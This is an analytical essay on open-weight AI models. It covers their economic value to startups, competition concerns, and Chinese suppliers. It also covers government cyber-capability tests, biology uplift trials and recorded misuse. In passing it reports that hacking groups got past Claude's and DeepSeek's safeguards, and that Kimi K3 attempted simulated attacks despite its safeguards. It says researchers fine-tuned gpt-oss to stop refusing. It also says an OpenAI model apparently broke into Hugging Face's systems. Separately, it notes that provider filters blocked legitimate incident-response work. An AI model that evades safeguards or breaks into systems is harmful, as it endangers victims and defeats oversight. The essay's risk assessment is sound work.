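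The evidence from companies that build on models is mostly anecdotal. Taboga cites press reports that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars, and one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and under 50 cents with DeepSeek. Savings like these could pay for several engineers, but they are also the cases people are most likely to talk about, so they may not be typical.

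Impink and Wright (2025), in *Can startups generate a competitive advantage with open AI tools?*, matched software startups that adopted generative AI with similar ones that did not, and compared how much funding they raised. Adopters raised about 15% less, and the shortfall was largest in markets where many similar startups had adopted AI. But startups that aimed at broad markets and adopted the technology within six months of its release raised about 30% more.

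The study does not appear to measure the use of open-weight models, though its result looks like evidence against the industry's claims. Its adopters are startups that "use generative AI in open product development", which seems to mean building software in public, for example on the code-sharing site GitHub. A startup that published code for connecting to a closed model could fit that description. Funding is also an ambiguous measure of success, since a company with lower costs may need to raise less. And matching cannot rule out hidden differences between startups that adopted AI and those that did not.

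Impink and Wright suggest that AI does little to help a startup raise money when competitors can easily copy the advantage. Anyone can download an open model, so the model alone is unlikely to set a startup apart. Competition may then force the startup to pass much of the saving on to its customers, which would be good for the economy but would not make the startup more valuable.

*The Economic and Workforce Impacts of Open Source AI* (2025), a Linux Foundation report, says that 89% of organisations that have adopted AI use open-source AI in some form, and that about two-thirds of organisations consider it cheaper to deploy than proprietary AI. Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open weights, commissioned the report. The figures support the view that open models are popular and that users think they save money, but they don't show whether firms that use open models do better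 than similar firms that don't.

### Control of computing power and distribution

Some critics doubt that cheaper models make the industry more competitive. In *Open (For Business)* (2023), Widder, West and Whittaker argue that a few large companies control the computing power, data and distribution channels that an AI business needs, and that publishing weights leaves this control in place. NTIA had similar doubts about competition between developers of advanced models.

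Competition authorities have raised related concerns. US Federal Trade Commission staff examined Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). They warned that such deals could limit other developers' access to computing power and skilled staff, and make it harder for the AI partners to change cloud provider. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, in its *AI Foundation Models: Update Paper* (2024), found more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few large technology companies. It feared that these companies could restrict access to essential inputs and use their existing products to steer customers' choices.

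FTC staff wrote in 2024 that open-weight models could lower costs and give consumers more choice, and neither agency concluded that open models are useless for competition. The agencies were mainly warning about what might happen, and their reports do not measure how openness affects startups.

Later events support part of the critique. Nvidia's rising sales and Moonshot's shortage of capacity suggest that computing power remained scarce and valuable even as models became cheap. But a startup that rents a model can benefit from a 90% lower price no matter who makes the chips. The critics also wrote mainly about large American companies and did not foresee how much of the competition would come from China.

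### Chinese suppliers and who benefits

Chinese labs now supply most of the capable open models that developers use. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter had open weights, according to Mozilla, and Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. Yicai Global reports that in the week to 22 November, six Chinese models in the top nine handled 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens. A year earlier, only one Chinese model was in the top nine. The free version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was the only American open model in the top ten in early December, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*.

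Startups in any country can use these models, so much of the benefit goes to buyers outside China. American inference providers can also earn money by hosting them, while the Chinese developers have found it harder to profit. On the software task where OpenRouter's customers spend most, Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of spending and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, took 10.1%, according to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*, an article from a Chinese state outlet (陈, 2026).

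Some startups can't use Chinese models freely. Australia has banned DeepSeek products from federal government systems, and banks and hospitals may worry about Chinese laws that require companies to cooperate with state intelligence. A startup can keep its data out of China by running the weights locally, but it would still need to check the model for censorship or security flaws acquired in training.

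A startup can keep using a Chinese model it has already downloaded, but it depends on the developer to release the next one. In August 2026, DeepSeek more than doubled its price for output tokens, according to Mozilla. Other hosts could undercut that price because they had the weights. Weak revenue gives Chinese labs a reason to consider keeping future models closed, which would prevent other hosts from offering those models at a lower price.

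## What tests and incidents show about the added risk

The Chinese models that startups now rely on are just as cheap for criminals. How much danger that adds depends partly on the capability lag, which is how long the best open models take to match the best closed ones. When a dangerous ability appears in a closed model, a long lag gives defenders time to prepare for it. If the lag is short, people whose use nobody monitors may soon get the same ability from an open model.

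### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a comparison of models' cyber capability, the skills needed to break into computer systems. AISI found that leading open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

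The four-month figure comes from testing models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background and little security knowledge, and the hardest require at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as two closed models released four months earlier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

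The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, where a model must carry out a whole attack on its own. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence, because it has few such networks and a model may stall for lack of long-term planning rather than hacking skill. The networks also lack active defenders, so they are easier to attack than well-protected real ones. But AISI did not try to get the most out of the open models, and it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

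At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. An attacker who can afford dozens of attempts with a cheaper model may not need the most reliable one.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were due to be released. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models (CAISI, 2026). It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so in 20 cases on average.

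A single figure for the lag hides this unevenness. No model had completed The Last Ones until Claude Mythos Preview did so in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). An open model therefore completed it about three months later, but much less reliably than the best closed models.

Kimi K3 attempted all of these attacks despite its safeguards. Even when safeguards work, nobody can count on them to last once a model's weights are released.

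Later estimates do not show the gap closing. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the newer GLM-5.3 matches the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on a cyber index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the lag in general capability had averaged four months since January. The methods differ too much to show whether the cyber gap has widened since July.

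Even if open models stay as far behind closed ones as they are now, much stronger models would become publicly available. In December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. This network has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers do not get the same help. GPT-6.2 Astra was released in November, so if open models stay four to seven months behind, people could download one that matches it by about the middle of 2027.

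### Controlled tests of misuse

Benchmarks compare models with one another, but the added risk also depends on how much a model helps a person do harm. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst-case risk. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. They trained private versions of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking, then compared these versions with OpenAI's closed model o3 and other companies' open models.

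On most tests, the altered gpt-oss scored below o3, which OpenAI had already placed below its "High" risk level. In biology, that level means a model can meaningfully help novices trying to create known threats. The altered model scored slightly higher than other open models on some biology tests, but on most biology tests another open model already scored about as well as the version OpenAI planned to release. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete a simulated hacking attack without hints. OpenAI's safety advisers reviewed the tests and agreed that the model did not reach the High level, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

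OpenAI was judging its own product, and the result depends on which models it chose for comparison. In the biology tests, the researchers compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, because they assumed a criminal could get round the public version's safeguards. If those safeguards are harder to get round than they assumed, releasing gpt-oss added more risk than the comparison suggests. But the researchers did not retrain the rival open models as they had retrained gpt-oss, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

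In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. The first group, of 76 people, could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants worked alone in a laboratory for eight weeks on tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

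The main measure was whether a participant finished all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through each procedure. These results are reasonable evidence against a very large effect from the models of that time, but only weak evidence against a modest one.

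AI helped novices far more with biology tasks done on a computer than with lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI outperformed both experts and novices who had only the internet. The most likely explanation for the difference is that handling cells and equipment takes practice that text cannot supply.

Neither the gpt-oss assessment nor the laboratory trial can show how much risk late-2026 models add. A co-author of the trial, writing for the AI evaluator METR (2026), called it a snapshot of mid-2025. Given the four-month lag Epoch AI found between closed and open models, open models have probably overtaken most of the closed models that participants used, so the trial measured weaker help than people can now download. All the models in the trial were closed, so it also measured the effect of AI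 in general rather than the added effect of open weights.

### Recorded misuse

The best-documented harm from open weights is probably still fake sexual images of real people, which Kapoor and colleagues examined. Many of the recorded cases with language models involve hacking, and closed models appear in them at least as often as open ones.

Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED story, describes attacks by four groups between May and August 2026. The security firm CrowdStrike found that the groups mostly used Claude but also used DeepSeek's open-weight models. Their targets included government bodies in Brazil and Colombia, and one group that targeted Argentine health care compromised at least 15 organisations. All four groups got past the models' safeguards, so keeping Claude's weights closed did not protect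 the victims.

Other cases involve DeepSeek more directly. Poireault (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, reported that a Chinese-speaking attacker used its models against organisations in Asia. According to Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), a Bloomberg story, state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine work and to write advanced malware. A before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the increase AI caused. Attackers can also reach DeepSeek's models through the company's API, and if these attackers did, the published weights may have made no difference.

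Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that researchers at the technology company Cisco found mostly closed models in chat logs that hackers had left exposed online. But the sample may lean towards closed models, because the logs included histories from Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, whose makers sell them.

A low number of recorded cases would be weak evidence that open models are safe, because closed developers can look for misuse and open developers mostly cannot. Anthropic (2026) could report on suspected state-backed groups, criminals and spyware vendors among Claude's users because it runs the service they used. Nobody can monitor private copies of open models this way. CrowdStrike could study its four groups only because they had left their servers open to the internet. If investigators identified nine in ten attacks that used closed models and one in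 ten that used open ones, closed models would appear to be used in nine times as many attacks even if the true numbers were equal.

Many people want models without safeguards. The security company ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored", and people downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days, according to Alger (2026). ThreatDown, which sells protection against threats from such models, warns that they "leave nothing to monitor" when run locally. The download figure does not measure how many people misuse the models, because some users want fiction or frank medical answers, and one person may download a model many times.

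A break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard it is to identify the model behind an attack. AI agents entered the company's systems in July 2026, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that investigators did not know whether the attacker was using a closed or an open model. Five days later, OpenAI announced that one of its own models was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). If a stranger had been running a private copy of an open model, perhaps no developer could have identified it.

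### Defenders and safety researchers

Open weights helped Hugging Face respond to that break-in. Its staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, including real attack commands. They first tried closed models through commercial APIs, but the providers' filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. They also avoided sending the stolen passwords and other sensitive data to an outside provider.

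Although Hugging Face profits from open models, it added that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on closed ones. After the breach, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted security teams fuller use of its models, according to TechRadar. If Hugging Face had had that access beforehand, the open model would have mattered less. A small company without such access might still have no alternative to an open model.

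Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Amodei made a similar argument about biology. Delangue and Papadatos could both be right about different defenders, since a technology company with its own security staff can use a new model immediately. One well-described incident cannot show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

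The benefit to safety research is less disputed. AISI notes that some of this research, including some of its own, requires access to model weights. Much safety research can probably use models somewhat behind the frontier, but researchers studying a new ability need a model that has it.

### Making released models safer

Safeguards added after training may not last, so a developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss and also cut several biology datasets by about half. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not made those cuts. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the cuts had little effect.

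A more hopeful paper, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, reports that filtering training data can build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking, because a company can do without a model that knows about dangerous viruses, but the knowledge needed to attack software overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write and repair it.

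Managing the risks of open-weight models still involves unsolved technical problems, as the title of the research agenda *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests. AISI thinks combining several measures could meaningfully reduce the risk, though none guarantees safety. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach OpenAI's High level if progress continues, and that releasing them safely will then require new methods.

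### A break-even calculation

None of this evidence gives the probability of a disaster, but we can calculate how high it would have to be for a restriction to be worth its cost. Suppose that restricting open weights costs the economy B a year, and that leaving them unrestricted adds an annual probability p of a loss L. The expected annual loss is p × L, which equals the cost of the restriction when p = B/L.

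The two values for B come from Nagle and Yue's estimates for 2025: $1.23 billion, the top of their range for what users of open models saved, and $24.8 billion, what buyers could have saved by switching to them. The value for L, $10 trillion, is an assumed loss from a severe pandemic. The table also gives results for losses of $1 trillion and $100 trillion.

| Assumed loss (L) | Break-even p if B is $1.23 billion | Break-even p if B is $24.8 billion |
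|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | about 1 in 800 a year | about 1 in 40 a year |
| $10 trillion | about 1 in 8,000 a year | about 1 in 400 a year |
| $100 trillion | about 1 in 80,000 a year | about 1 in 4,000 a year |

If buyers had lost the larger estimated benefit (B), they would have missed an opportunity rather than lost money they already had. The smaller estimate is probably too low for 2026, because the use of open models has grown so quickly. Both estimates leave out unmeasured spillovers. The risk side of the calculation also omits smaller, more frequent harms such as ransomware.

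Forecasts help a little in estimating p. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. If open weights accounted for a quarter of that increase, they would reach the 1-in-8,000 threshold only if the original chance of a $10 trillion outbreak was about 1 in 2,000 a year. The 2025 trial found a benefit well short of fivefold, but it tested models that are now old.

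The break-even risk also depends on how much of the added risk a restriction removes. An American rule that left Chinese labs free to publish equally capable models might remove only a tenth of it. The added risk would then have to be ten times as high to justify the same cost, or about 1 in 800 a year with the smaller B and a $10 trillion loss. A limit on only the most capable models would cost less than B. If it cost a tenth of the smaller B and removed all the added risk, it would break even at an added risk of about 1 in 80,000 a year.
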